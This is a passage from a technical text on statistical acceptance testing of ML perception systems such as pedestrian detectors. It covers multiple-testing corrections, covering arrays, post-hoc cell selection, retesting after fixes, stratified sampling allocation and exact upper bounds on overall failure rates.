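$$n \ge \frac{\ln(\alpha/m)}{\ln(1-p)} = \frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-p)}+\frac{\ln m}{-\ln(1-p)}.$$

For 720 cells and a 1% limit, the second term is 6.579/0.01005 = 654.6. Adding it to the 298.07 for a single cell gives 952.7, which rounds up to 953 inputs per cell. The second term grows with the logarithm of the number of cells, so ten times as many cells would require another 229 inputs in each.

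If the m bounds are independent and each is too low with probability a, all of them hold with probability (1 − a)<sup>m</sup>. The Šidák correction sets this equal to 1 − α, which gives a = 1 − (1 − α)<sup>1/m</sup>, slightly larger than α/m.

| Cells | Risk per cell (Bonferroni) | Inputs per cell (Bonferroni) | Inputs per cell (Šidák) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 299 | 299 |
| 16 | 0.31% | 574 | 572 |
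| 100 | 0.05% | 757 | 754 |
| 720 | 0.0069% | 953 | 951 |
| 7,680 | 0.00065% | 1,189 | 1,186 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.0000048% | 1,678 | 1,675 |

The Šidák correction saves two or three inputs per cell compared with the union bound, but it needs an assumption about how the errors are related. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* bounds how often a perception system reports each state for each true state, and uses the union bound because it holds under any dependence. These bounds are dependent because all the counts for one true state come from the same images, and each image counts towards only one reported state.

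Pairwise cells share images too, which makes their bounds dependent. This is harmless for upper bounds if the images are independent of each other. A single miss raises the bounds of all 45 cells that contain the image, so the bounds tend to be correct together, and the probability that they all hold is at least Šidák's product. With two images per cell, this matters little.

The bounds must hold simultaneously when a later calculation uses all of them. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, divide the distance between a car and an obstacle into bins and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection rate in each. A program then uses all the intervals to calculate the probability that the car stops in time. One wrong interval could make that probability wrong, so each of the |S| intervals is allowed an error probability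 of α/|S|, so that the total risk is at most α.

They tested the method on a version of the YOLO11 detector in a driving simulator. They collected 181,000 images from 500 approaches at constant speed, then ran 500 braking tests, 330 of which ended in a crash. For every bin width they tried, their method's range contained the safety probability measured in the braking tests. The range from an earlier method, which uses the observed detection rates without intervals, never did. Their full method also widens each interval to allow for detection rates that change within a bin. Without this step, the results were correct only for narrow bins.

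Halving the bin width halves the number of images in each bin and doubles the number of bins. Each bin then needs a stricter confidence level, which adds 69 error-free images to the number required for a 1% limit. The union bound allows for dependence between bins but not between images in the same bin. Each approach contributed nearly nine successive images to every five-metre bin, so a binomial interval that treats these as independent draws is too narrow.

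### Certifying only the cells that passed

A team may plan an acceptance test, find that three of its 100 cells fail, and publish the other 97 as conditions in which the detector meets the limit. The 5% guarantee does not apply to this list. Suppose 20 of the 100 disjoint cells have a true failure rate of exactly 1%. With 299 inputs per cell, each of the 20 has a 5% chance of passing, and there is a 64% chance that at least one of them gets onto the list. In the acceptance test, such a pass does no harm because another bad cell would almost certainly fail, and the system would be rejected.

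The Bonferroni correction also works for a certified list. Only cells over the limit can be false entries, so with b such cells the chance of any false entry is at most bα/m, which is no more than α. Because the team does not know b, it has to divide by m, which is much stricter than necessary if most cells are good.

Holm's procedure can require fewer inputs than testing every cell at α/m. The team tests the cell with the strongest evidence at α/m, then the next strongest at α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first cell that does not pass. Suppose 700 of the 720 cells have 953 inputs each and the other 20 are hard to fill. If no input fails, the 700 large cells pass and the team tests the next cell at 5%/20, so 597 inputs are enough for each of the remaining 20. If all the cells have the same number of inputs, Holm's procedure saves nothing in a zero-failure test, because the first step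 needs 953.

Li and Yu issue certified lists for medical image classifiers and correct for multiple tests, counting one test for every combination of a candidate decision rule and a claim about it. For chest X-rays this gives about 12,000 tests, so certifying a 1% limit on harmful errors for all severe cases together would require 1,233 such cases without an error, and they had 366. Choosing a single rule in advance, on separate data, would lower the requirement to 459.

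For skin lesions, the correction covers about 1,350 tests. Li and Yu certify that the error rate for melanoma is within a 5% limit, with an upper bound of 4.88% from 302 cases. They refuse the same claim for squamous-cell carcinoma, which would need 199 error-free cases. This refusal does not affect the melanoma certificate, which is the advantage of a certified list over an acceptance test.

A team can avoid the correction by fixing the order of the cells beforehand, testing them one after another at the full 5% level, and stopping at the first cell that fails. The list of certified cells can contain a false entry only if the first bad cell in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. However, one unlucky miss ends the list. With disjoint cells, 299 inputs per cell and a true failure rate of 0.01% in each, the team certifies about 33 cells on average before one fails.

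Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, measured the benefit of a fixed order. The system sorts requests to a personal assistant and answers from stored responses when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Basu compared 100 candidate thresholds, starting with the most cautious. With Hoeffding's bound and a union bound over all 100, the system could answer 73.8% of requests while keeping a 10% limit on wrong answers at 90% confidence. The fixed order raised this to 94.0%. Thresholds have a natural order because a more cautious one never gives more wrong answers. Cells seldom have one, although a team may be able to rank them by how much it needs each certificate.

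Basu also tried to give each type of request its own guarantee. The data set had eight types and 549 examples for setting the threshold. Only calendar requests, the largest type with 167 examples, supported a 10% limit, and the system could then answer 60.7% of them. The other seven types had 32 to 78 examples each. In a second data set with 20 types, the largest type had 16 examples and none got a guarantee.

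Basu concludes from Hoeffding's bound that each type needs about 120 examples. The exact binomial bound needs only 22 error-free examples to show an error rate below 10% at 90% confidence, so even the smallest type, with 32 examples, could have qualified at a threshold where the system made no mistakes on it. However, each of the eight tests allowed a 10% chance of wrongly certifying a type. To have 90% confidence that every type on the certified list meets the limit, the Bonferroni correction raises the minimum from 22 examples to 42, which excludes the smallest type again. Basu's data are text, but the arithmetic is the same for images.

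### How pairwise cells share inputs

Each image counts towards 45 of the 720 cells, one for each pair of attributes. The 16 cells for a single pair share no images, so the minimum for all 720 cells is 16 × 299 = 4,784 images, or 16 × 953 = 15,248 with the correction for 720 cells. If each cell needed its own images, the corrected total would be 720 × 953, or about 686,000.

| Cells | Number | Minimum inputs at 299 per cell | Corrected inputs per cell | Corrected minimum |
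|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-way | 40 | 1,196 | 666 | 2,664 |
| Pairwise | 720 | 4,784 | 953 | 15,248 |
| 3-way | 7,680 | 19,136 | 1,189 | 76,096 |
| Full combinations | 1,048,576 | 313.5 million | 1,678 | 1.76 billion |

The minimum can be reached only if one set of images fills all 45 groups of 16 cells evenly. In combinatorial testing, a test set that contains every combination is called a covering array, and its index is the number of times each combination is guaranteed to appear. The usual goal is an index of 1, but a team that wants to estimate failure rates needs 299 or 953. Sets that fill every group evenly do exist, and the construction for ten four-valued attributes is short.

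1. Label the four values of each attribute as elements of the four-element field, a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide using only four numbers.
2. List all 64 triples (a, b, c) of these numbers. Each triple is one row of the table, and each row will describe one image.
3. Give each attribute its own three weights x, y and z, and let its value in a row be xa + yb + zc. No attribute's weights may be a multiple of another's. There are 21 sets of weights that satisfy this, more than enough for ten attributes.
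4. Any two attributes then take each of their 16 combinations in exactly four of the 64 rows.

Stacking 75 of these 64-row tables gives 4,800 rows with exactly 300 images in each pairwise cell, only 16 rows more than the minimum. Getting at least 953 images per cell takes 239 tables, or 15,296 rows. A similar table with 256 rows contains every 3-way combination four times. The team should shuffle the value labels from one table to the next. Without shuffling, the team would test the same 64 full combinations 75 times, and the images in "night and rain" would show only four combinations of the other eight attributes.

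The construction assumes that every combination is possible and that the team can produce it on request. These assumptions are realistic in a simulator but much harder to meet on a real road. Real attributes can also exclude each other, as when fog leaves a distant pedestrian invisible, and each excluded combination breaks the even pattern, so the total rises above the minimum. If the team draws images from real traffic, the rarest cell determines how many it must draw. A cell that holds one image in a thousand needs about 299,000 draws to collect 299 images. An evenly filled set avoids these extra draws, but its images are not drawn from each cell's operational distribution.

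Sharing also makes it easier for a good system to pass. With a true failure rate of 0.01%, the chance that none of the 4,784 images fails is 62%, compared with 5% for 100 disjoint cells of 299 images each. But a single miss fails 45 pairwise cells at once, so 45 failed cells may all come from one missed pedestrian.

### Hamlet and Taylor's twenty subdomains

Under the Bonferroni formula, the number of samples needed per cell grows only logarithmically with the number of cells. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, were much more pessimistic about partitioning for conventional software. They argue that dividing a program's inputs into L parts "turns one problem into L problems", each harder than the original, because assurance about the whole requires higher assurance about every part.

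Their calculation assumes a tester who wants h, the probability of a hidden failure anywhere in the program, to be very small. If each of the L subdomains (their word for cells) has a hidden failure with probability p, then h = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>L</sup>, so each subdomain needs p = 1 − (1 − h)<sup>1/L</sup>. For 20 subdomains and h = 0.1%, p is 0.005%. At 90% confidence, each subdomain then needs about 46,000 tests without a failure, or about 920,000 for all 20. For the same h, their model of random testing over the undivided program gives 48,300 tests.

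Dividing the program takes 19 times as many tests as testing it whole at 90% confidence, and seven times as many at 50%. It takes fewer tests only at very low confidence, such as 1%. Hamlet and Taylor's table lists the first two ratios as 38 and 14, twice what their formulas give.

The formula for p has the same form as Šidák's, but it divides the limit on the failure rate instead of the risk of a wrong bound. Šidák's correction increases the sample size only logarithmically with the number of cells, while Hamlet and Taylor's division makes each subdomain's task about 20 times larger. Their result therefore applies to a very strong acceptance claim, that no subdomain contains a hidden failure, and not to a team that wants every cell below a fixed 1%. That team needs 299 inputs per cell for an acceptance claim, however many cells there are.

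The comparison is also uneven if one reads p and h as failure rates. A program that fails less than 0.005% of the time in every subdomain also fails less than 0.005% of the time overall, a much stronger result than the 0.1% that the random test supports. The figure of 48,300 random tests also depends on treating a success and a failure in each subdomain as separate kinds of result, 40 in all, and Hamlet and Taylor concede that this subdivision seems arbitrary. With the plain zero-failure formula, the random test would need only 2,302 inputs, and the divided test would need 400 times as many, because it has 20 subdomains, each with a limit 20 times stricter.

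### Cells chosen after seeing the results

All the calculations so far assume that the team fixed its cells before seeing any results. Suppose it tests 400 images from "night and rain" and the detector misses three pedestrians, all in dark clothing. The team then redraws the cell as "night, rain and no dark clothing", which leaves about 300 images with no misses, and reports that the new cell passes the 1% limit.

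This coincidence is quite likely. The cell leaves eight attributes free, each with four values. If the values are equally common and unrelated to the misses, three missed pedestrians share a value of one given attribute with probability 1/16. The chance that they share a value of at least one of the eight is 40%. With two misses, that chance is 90%. A team willing to exclude whichever value its misses share can therefore often remove all its failures from the cell, even when the failure rate is the same everywhere. Hamlet and Taylor compare partitions found in this way to "shoot first and paint the target where the arrow falls", an archery scheme they credit to the cartoonist Walt Kelly.

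Redrawing cells is still useful for finding faults. The team may well be right about dark clothing, but it needs a different sample to show that.

One remedy is to correct for every cell that the team could have chosen. With 1,198 inputs per cell and a Bonferroni correction over all 8,440 cells that fix one, two or three attributes, the team can inspect all the results and report any cells it likes. Li and Yu rely on the same property when they test a whole family of decision rules and then pick one. They fix the family before looking at the test results and warn that adding a candidate after seeing failed tests requires a new argument for validity.

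A bound computed from fresh data is valid for any cell, even one that nobody could have listed in advance. The team can split its images at random, search one part for weak and strong conditions, and test the chosen cell on the other. The team can use any search method, because the second part plays no role in the search. However, the images used in the search cannot count towards the bound.

*Chiseling* (Cheng, Spector and Janson, 2025) introduces a less wasteful method for problems such as finding the patients who benefit from a drug. The analyst starts with the whole population and repeatedly cuts away part of it, looking only at the data already cut away. The data inside the remaining region are unseen, so they behave like a fresh random sample from it. At any step the analyst can use part of the 5% risk to test the current region, and the procedure stops at the first success.

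The team testing the pedestrian detector could exclude unlit streets, examine the misses on those streets, use them to decide to exclude distant pedestrians too, and then test whether the detector finds more than 99% of the remaining pedestrians. For yes-or-no outcomes, the guarantee is exact if the data points are independent draws from one distribution. In simulations and on data from a survey experiment, Cheng and colleagues found better subgroups than existing methods with comparable guarantees did. The guarantee covers only the average over the final region, so that region may still contain a bad cell.

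### Retesting after a fix

Developers usually repair a detector that fails a test. Suppose a detector misses 3% of pedestrians in "night and rain", and therefore about nine of the 299 in the sample. The developers add those nine images to the training data, and the new version gets all 299 right. If it has only learned the nine images, its failure rate in the cell is still about 3%, but the zero-failure formula gives a bound of 1%.

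Hamlet and Taylor describe the same problem in ordinary software. Once developers have fixed the faults that a set of tests exposed, there is no reason to believe those tests have any further significance, yet the final test before a release is often of this kind.

Using new images for each attempt removes the learning problem, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of a false pass. A detector with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing a test of 299 images without a failure. If ten such versions each face 299 new images, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. To keep the total chance within 5%, the team has to divide that 5% among the attempts. For example, it can allow 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second and half the previous share for each later one. For a 1% limit, the first four attempts then need 368, 437, 505 and 574 images without a failure,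 an increase of about 69 each time.

A team can reuse one test set if the developers learn almost nothing from it. An independent tester can keep the images secret and answer only "pass" or "fail" for each version. As long as every answer is "fail", the developers know only that all earlier versions failed, so the next version does not depend on the particular images. The union bound over the planned attempts then applies. For ten attempts, each gets a risk of 0.5%, and one secret set of 528 images per cell is enough for all of them. If the tester also reveals which cells failed, the developers can adapt to the images and the calculation no longer holds.

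A repair also affects the cells that had already passed. Retraining a neural network to find people in dark coats at night changes the weights it uses in daylight, so the earlier results apply only to the old version. The team has to test all 720 pairwise cells again, unless it can show that the new version gives the same outputs as the old one in the cells it wants to skip.

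## Combining cells into one overall failure rate

Bounds for separate cells do not tell a car maker how often the detector will fail in use. A detector that misses 10% of pedestrians on unlit roads at night is far more dangerous where a fifth of all encounters happen there than where one in fifty does. The overall failure rate takes this into account by averaging the cell failure rates in proportion to the cell weights:

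$$\theta=\sum_c w_c\,\theta_c.$$

The formula applies only to a partition, so a team can use it on the 16 cells of any one pair of attributes but not on all 720 pairwise cells at once.

### The weighted estimate

A team that has found k<sub>c</sub> failures among n<sub>c</sub> inputs from each cell can put the observed rates in place of the true ones. Survey statisticians, who call the cells strata, call the result the stratified estimator:

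$$\hat\theta=\sum_c w_c\,\frac{k_c}{n_c}.$$

This estimator is unbiased if the team draws each cell's inputs at random from that cell's operational distribution. Over many repetitions of the test, the observed rate in each cell then averages θ<sub>c</sub>, so the weighted sum averages θ, the true overall rate. The team can choose any number of inputs for each cell, as long as every cell gets at least one and the choice does not depend on the results.

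The number of inputs does affect the precision. The samples from different cells are independent, so their variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\sum_c w_c^2\,\frac{\theta_c(1-\theta_c)}{n_c}.$$

The square root of this variance is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs shows both effects. One tester used 900 cats and 100 dogs, the other used the reverse, and they reported 94% and 86% accuracy. If they instead weight the failure rates for cats and dogs by the animals' real shares, both get 4/7 × 5% + 3/7 × 15% = 9.3%, or 90.7% accuracy.

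The two weighted results agree on average, but they are not equally precise. The standard error is 1.6 percentage points for the tester with 900 cats and 1.3 points for the one with 900 dogs. A sample of 571 cats and 429 dogs, which matches the real ratio, would have reduced it to 0.9 points. Liu and Kott express this loss of precision as an effective sample size, θ̂(1 − θ̂) divided by the estimated variance. This is the number of inputs that a simple random sample, drawn without regard to cells, would need for the same precision. With the true rates, the effective sample size is 335 for the tester with 900 cats and 465 for the other, although both labelled 1,000 images.

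### Dividing the inputs among the cells

Suppose the team can label 4,000 images and divides the operating conditions by lighting alone. Equal allocation gives every cell 1,000 images. Proportional allocation gives each cell its share of real traffic, n<sub>c</sub> = n w<sub>c</sub>. Neyman allocation, which bears the name of the statistician who defined confidence intervals, gives the smallest possible variance. One more input in a cell lowers the variance by about w<sub>c</sub><sup>2</sup> θ<sub>c</sub>(1 − θ<sub>c</sub>)/n<sub>c</sub><sup>2</sup>, and the team can improve its plan by moving inputs between cells until this gain is the same everywhere. That happens when

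$$n_c \propto w_c\sqrt{\theta_c(1-\theta_c)}.$$

| Cell | Weight | Failure rate | Equal | Proportional | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 70% | 0.5% | 1,000 | 2,800 | 2,072 |
| Dusk | 10% | 1% | 1,000 | 400 | 418 |
| Lit night | 15% | 2% | 1,000 | 600 | 881 |
| Unlit night | 5% | 10% | 1,000 | 200 | 629 |
| Standard error of the overall rate (1.25%) | | | 0.179 points | 0.173 points | 0.151 points |
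| Effective sample size | | | 3,854 | 4,145 | 5,434 |

A simple random sample of 4,000 images has a standard error of 0.176 points. Equal allocation has a slightly larger standard error because it puts three quarters of the images in cells that make up 30% of the traffic. That leaves too few images to estimate the daylight rate precisely, and the daylight rate has most of the weight in the overall failure rate.

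Proportional allocation never does worse than a simple random sample. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, trace the benefit of stratifying to the law of total variance. For failure rates, the law reads

$$\theta(1-\theta)=\sum_c w_c\,\theta_c(1-\theta_c)+\sum_c w_c(\theta_c-\theta)^2.$$

The left side determines the variance of a simple random sample. The last sum comes from differences in failure rate between cells, and proportional allocation removes it by fixing the number of inputs from each cell. In the example, 0.01234 = 0.01191 + 0.00043, so proportional allocation lowers the variance by only 3.5%.

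Proportional allocation usually gains little when failures are rare, because the share of the variance it removes cannot exceed the highest failure rate of any cell. If no cell has a failure rate above 2%, it reduces the number of inputs needed by at most 2%, however the team draws the cells.

Neyman allocation can save far more inputs. If all failures happened on unlit roads at night, and the team knew this, it could test only there and would need no more than a twentieth of the inputs. But using the rule requires knowing the failure rates that the test is supposed to measure. If the team in the example believes that the daylight rate is 0.05% when it is really 0.5%, it takes only 1,016 daylight images, and the effective sample size falls to 3,973, which eliminates the whole gain. If it believes the rate is 0.01%, the effective sample size falls to 2,366.

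A small pilot test does not reliably prevent this. The detector has a 61% chance of making no mistakes in 100 daylight images, and a team that puts the observed rate of zero into the formula would assign no further images to daylight. One protection is to give every cell at least half of its proportional share and distribute only the rest by Neyman's rule. The variance is then at most twice that of proportional allocation.

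### What experiments with neural networks found

A neural network usually outputs a confidence with each answer, which often hints at where its failures are. Li and colleagues grouped inputs by this confidence and sampled more from the low-confidence groups. The method did very well when the network suited the data it was used on. When it did not, precision dropped drastically, because a network that predicts poorly in a new setting also gives unreliable confidence values. Teams usually run such a test because they suspect this mismatch, so Li and colleagues instead chose inputs whose activations in the network's last hidden layer resembled those of the whole data set. This method needed about half as many labels as a simple random sample to reach the same precision.

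Five years later, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) ran a larger comparison in *DeepSample*, testing eight sampling schemes on nine image classifiers and two networks that predict a car's steering angle. Their stratified scheme sorted the inputs into ten groups by a number that requires no labels, such as the confidence or a measure of how unusual the input is for the network. It then applied Neyman's rule, using the spread of that number in place of the unknown spread of the failures. They repeated each test 30 times, with 200 labels in the main experiment and 50 to 800 in others, and compared the estimates with the accuracy on the fully labelled data.

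Stratified sampling was among the three most precise schemes in 22 of 24 combinations of error measure and setting. Simple random sampling, which uses no information about the inputs, was in the top three in 12. Two schemes were clearly worse than the rest, but most other differences between pairs of schemes were not statistically significant. One of those two, which the same team had designed earlier, was among the best at finding failures. Stratifying also helped to find failures. On handwritten digits, stratifying by confidence found 38 failures per 200 labels, compared with 15 for simple random sampling.

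The ranking did not hold for other kinds of input. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) repeated the comparison on 17 language models that classify program code. The models judged whether two pieces of code do the same thing, whether code contains a security hole, or which kinds of maintenance problem it has. With 200 labels, the typical error of simple random sampling was 2.5 percentage points on the first task and 3.4 on the other two. The formula gives 3.4 points for a model with 65% accuracy, and most of the models looking for security holes had an accuracy close to that.

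Asgari and colleagues tested the same stratified scheme on three tasks with seven different numbers for sorting the inputs. Of the 21 results, the scheme beat simple random sampling in seven, tied in one and lost in 13. It lost in all 12 results that sorted by the model's own certainty, such as its confidence, with errors of up to 5.9 points. A likely reason is that confident predictions form a large group in which the confidence hardly varies. The scheme takes few inputs from such a group, so a single failure among them moves the estimate a lot. Sorting by how unusual the input looked did better.

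Two schemes that spread their groups evenly over the range of the number performed best. One of them, which Asgari and colleagues call KCenterHT, had a lower error than simple random sampling in all 21 results, by 0.1 to 1.3 points. A drop from 3.4 to 3.0 points, which is common in these results, has the same effect as adding about 28% more labels.

Both studies grouped inputs by the network's behaviour instead of by attributes such as lighting, but the same variance formula applies. The classifiers in the 2024 study failed on 5% to 43% of their inputs, and the code models on 1% to 58%. Proportional allocation can help much less with a pedestrian detector that fails on 0.1% of its inputs.

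### Upper bounds on the combined rate

For a safety claim, the team needs an upper confidence bound on θ. As in a single cell, the estimate plus a multiple of its standard error is not a reliable bound, because it equals zero whenever no cell has a failure.

A common fix is to put the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula. Liu and Kott tested this in simulations with three cells of equal weight. When they took equal numbers of inputs from each cell, the 95% bound was right at least 95% of the time. When they took 10, 10 and 30 inputs, with the 30 from the cell with the lowest failure rate, the bound was right only 87.8% of the time in the worst case, at an overall failure rate of about 6%. When the cell with the highest failure rate had the most inputs, the bounds were too cautious. They advise against designs in which the sampled fraction varies widely between cells.

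*Inference about binary populations from stratified samples* describes and compares three other methods whose guarantees hold for every allocation, and gives program code for each. To see how they work, suppose a team has 30 recorded images, 10 in cell A and 20 in cell B. It tests five random images from each cell, and none fails. The team wants to know how many of the 30 images could fail.

**Wright's sum.** Wright (1991) computes simultaneous upper bounds for the cells and adds them up. If every cell bound is correct, so is their sum. The Šidák correction allows each of the two cell bounds a 2.5% risk of being too low. If cell A contained four failing images, five images drawn at random from it would all pass only 2.4% of the time, so its bound is three failing images. The bound for cell B is nine, which makes the total 12. This total is more cautious than necessary because it allows for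 very lucky samples in both cells at once.

Wendell and Schmee (1996) compute an upper bound directly from the overall estimate. For each candidate total of failing images, they consider every way of dividing those images among the cells and compute the P-value, which is the chance of an estimate at least as low as the observed one. The bound is the highest total whose largest P-value is at least 5%. In the example, eight failing images could all lie in cell B, where a random sample of five would miss them all 5.1% of the time. With nine, the P-value is at most 3.0% for any division, so the bound is eight.

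This search becomes impractical with many cells. For example, 300 failures can be divided among ten cells of 400 inputs each in about 6.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> ways. In *Exact and Conservative Inference for the Average Treatment Effect in Stratified Experiments*, Li, Spertus and Stark (2025) put the practical limit at about three cells. They use this method and Stark's method to build confidence intervals for treatment effects in clinical trials that divide their patients into groups.

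**Stark's combination.** Philip Stark's method also takes the largest P-value over all divisions, but it first computes a separate P-value p<sub>c</sub> for each cell and then combines them with Fisher's formula,

$$X^2=-2\sum_c \ln p_c.$$

If the assumed division is correct, X<sup>2</sup> exceeds any given value no more often than a chi-square variable with two degrees of freedom per cell. The combined P-value is the chance that such a variable is at least as large as X<sup>2</sup>. This choice lets a simple search find the worst division without trying the others.

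1. The search starts with the extreme case in which all 20 untested images fail. Five passing images then have a chance of 1 in 252 in cell A and 1 in 15,504 in cell B.
2. It changes one untested image from failing to passing, in whichever cell this raises the product of the P-values more. The first change in a cell multiplies the product by 6, and the next four by 3.5, 2.67, 2.25 and 2. These factors are the same in both cells, so the search alternates between them.
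3. It stops as soon as the combined P-value reaches 5%. After nine changes the P-value is 4.7%, and after ten it is 8.3%. Cell A then has no failing images left and cell B has ten, so the bound is ten.

Such a search is called greedy because it always takes the largest gain available. This one always finds the best solution because the factors within a cell only shrink, so taking the largest factor now never blocks a larger one later. Other greedy searches often miss the best solution.

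The chapter's own examples show how the methods compare on larger populations. The bounds in the table are numbers of failing items.

| Items in each cell | Tested | Failures found | Wendell–Schmee | Stark | Wright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 100 | 50, 25 | 0, 0 | 10 | 16 | 23 |
| 5,000, 3,000, 2,000 | 75, 50, 25 | 2, 1, 0 | 471 | 716 | 1,133 |
| 100, 100, 100 | 25, 25, 25 | 20, 0, 0 | 105 | 102 | 118 |
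| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 20, 0, 0, 0 | unfinished after a week | 107 | 131 |

Wendell and Schmee's method usually gives the lowest bound when it can run. Stark's method can be slightly better when the cells differ strongly, as in the third row. It is fast but conservative. It took under a second for the four cells in the last row, but in a simulation with 1,000 repetitions and a nominal confidence of 95%, its bound was at least as high as the true overall failure rate 99.9% of the time.

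### When no cell has a failure

For a detector that passes every test, the exact bound needs no search. The weighted estimate is zero only if no input fails, so Wendell and Schmee's P-value is the chance of seeing no failures. If the cells are so large that repeated draws do not matter, this chance is the product of (1 − θ<sub>c</sub>)<sup>n<sub>c</sub></sup> over all cells. The bound is the largest overall rate θ for which this product can still reach α.

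Write r for the smallest ratio n<sub>c</sub>/w<sub>c</sub> of any cell. Every n<sub>c</sub> is then at least r w<sub>c</sub>, and since the logarithm of 1 − θ<sub>c</sub> is never positive,

$$\sum_c n_c\ln(1-\theta_c)\;\le\; r\sum_c w_c\ln(1-\theta_c)\;\le\; r\ln(1-\theta).$$

The last step holds because the logarithm curves downwards, so the average of the logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. The chance of a test without failures is therefore at most (1 − θ)<sup>r</sup>, which gives the bound

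$$U = 1-\alpha^{1/r}.$$

With proportional allocation, n<sub>c</sub>/w<sub>c</sub> equals n in every cell, so r = n and the bound is the same as for a simple random sample of n inputs. Differences between the cells do not affect the bound, because a clean test is most likely when all cells have the same failure rate. With any other allocation, n<sub>c</sub>/w<sub>c</sub> is below n in at least one cell, so the bound is higher. Liu and Kott suggest the same formula as a floor for upper bounds when sampling fractions vary, and warn that it will often be very conservative.

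In the worst case, all the failures are in the cell with the smallest ratio. If that cell can hold them all, the exact bound is the cell's weight times its zero-failure bound. For low failure rates, this nearly equals U.

Suppose a team tests 300 inputs in each of ten cells and finds no failures. One cell has a weight of 0.5, and the other nine share the rest equally. The ratio of inputs to weight is 300/0.5 = 600 for the large cell and 5,400 for each small cell. The zero-failure bound for 300 inputs is 0.994%, so the exact overall bound is 0.5 × 0.994%, or about 0.5%. The 3,000 inputs therefore give about the same bound on the overall rate as 600 random inputs would.

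| Method, no failures in 3,000 inputs | 300 inputs in each cell | Proportional allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact worst case | 0.50% | 0.10% |
| Wright's sum with Šidák correction | 1.74% | 1.73% |
| Stark's method with Fisher's formula | 2.55% | 0.52% |

The proportional plan puts 1,500 inputs in the large cell and 166 or 167 in each small one, and lowers the exact bound to 0.1%. Wright's sum barely changes, because the higher bounds for the small cells offset the lower bound for the large one. With ten cells and no failures, Stark's method gives a much looser bound than the exact calculation, because Fisher's formula rejects a candidate rate only when the logarithms of the P-values add up to −15.7 or less, whereas the exact calculation needs only −3.0. When there are no failures, a team should use the exact formula, which works for any number of cells.

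The allocation that gives the best overall bound gives poor bounds for the separate cells. A small cell with 167 inputs has a bound of 1.8%, which is above a 1% limit. A team that wants both a 1% limit in every cell and an overall limit of 0.1% needs 1,498 inputs in the large cell and 299 in each of the others, or 4,189 in total. Neyman allocation does not help either. If the team used the Neyman plan from the lighting example on a nearly perfect detector and saw no failures among the 4,000 images, the overall bound would be 0.101%, compared with 0.075% under the proportional plan.

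### Cells without test inputs

If a cell has no test inputs, the data can't rule out that the system always fails there, so the cell adds its whole weight to the upper bound on the overall failure rate. Suppose snow makes up 2% of traffic, and a team tests 3,000 images, sampled in proportion from everything else, without a failure. The test bounds the failure rate outside snow at 0.1%, so the overall bound is 2% + 98% × 0.1%, or about 2.1%. It would be 0.1% if the 3,000 images had included snow in proportion, with no failures. More tests without snow can't bring the bound below 2%.

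A simple random sample of 3,000 inputs from all traffic does not have this problem, even though it can reach at most 3,000 of the 1,048,576 full combinations of the ten attributes. The bound is still 0.1%, because every combination had a chance of appearing in proportion to its weight, while the snow in the example had no such chance. An empty cell is therefore a problem only if the sampling could not have reached it, and a team that samples cell by cell has to include each one deliberately.

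If a cell is too rare to fill, the team can either merge it with a neighbouring cell and sample at random from the merged cell, or exclude that condition from those in which the system may operate. Merging works only if the random sample could have included the rare inputs. For example, merging "snow" into "rain" but testing only on rain would hide the lack of snow data.

A team can also use the rule of three to show that a missing cell is negligible. If the team draws 10,000 images at random from real traffic and finds none with a condition it named in advance, the weight of that condition is below 0.03% at 95% confidence. The condition can then add at most 0.03 percentage points to the overall bound, but the team has to include the 5% risk that the weight bound is wrong when it states its overall confidence.

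### Errors in the weights

All these calculations treat the weights as known. If the team uses weights w′<sub>c</sub> instead of the true ones, the estimate is off on average by

$$\sum_c (w'_c-w_c)\,\theta_c.$$

An error in the weights doesn't change the overall failure rate if all cells have the same failure rate. Otherwise, it changes the overall rate by the amount of misplaced weight times the difference in failure rate between the cells that gain weight and those that lose it. If Wiesbrock's testers assumed equal numbers of cats and dogs, they would move 7.1 points of weight from cats to dogs, whose failure rate is 10 points higher, and calculate an accuracy of 90.0% instead of 90.7%.

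For the pedestrian detector, errors in the assumed traffic shares matter most for rare cells with many failures. Suppose unlit night makes up 8% of the traffic instead of the assumed 5%, and daylight makes up 67%. The true overall failure rate is then 1.54%, but the weighted estimate still centres on 1.25%. The gap of 0.29 points is nearly twice the standard error of the Neyman plan. Labelling more images in each cell makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce this gap.

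The upper bound changes in the same way. In the ten-cell example, if the large cell has a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the exact bound rises from 0.50% to 0.60% with equal allocation, and from 0.10% to 0.12% with the proportional plan. Underestimating the weight of a small cell can distort the bound more. Suppose a team believes that a cell holds 0.1% of the traffic and gives it three of its 3,000 inputs, but the true share is 0.5%. If there are no failures, the team reports a bound of 0.1%, but the correct bound is 0.32%.

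The team can measure the weights on random images from real traffic. It only needs to record each image's attributes, without running the detector or checking its output. With N such images, the variance of the estimate grows by Σ w<sub>c</sub>(θ<sub>c</sub> − θ)<sup>2</sup>/N. For the Neyman plan in the lighting example, weights from 1,000 images add 19% to the variance, and weights from 10,000 images add 2%. For an upper bound, the team can split its risk between the weights and the test results, for example 1% for a range on each weight (with a correction for the number of cells) and 4% for the test results. It then reports the highest bound for any weights within these ranges.

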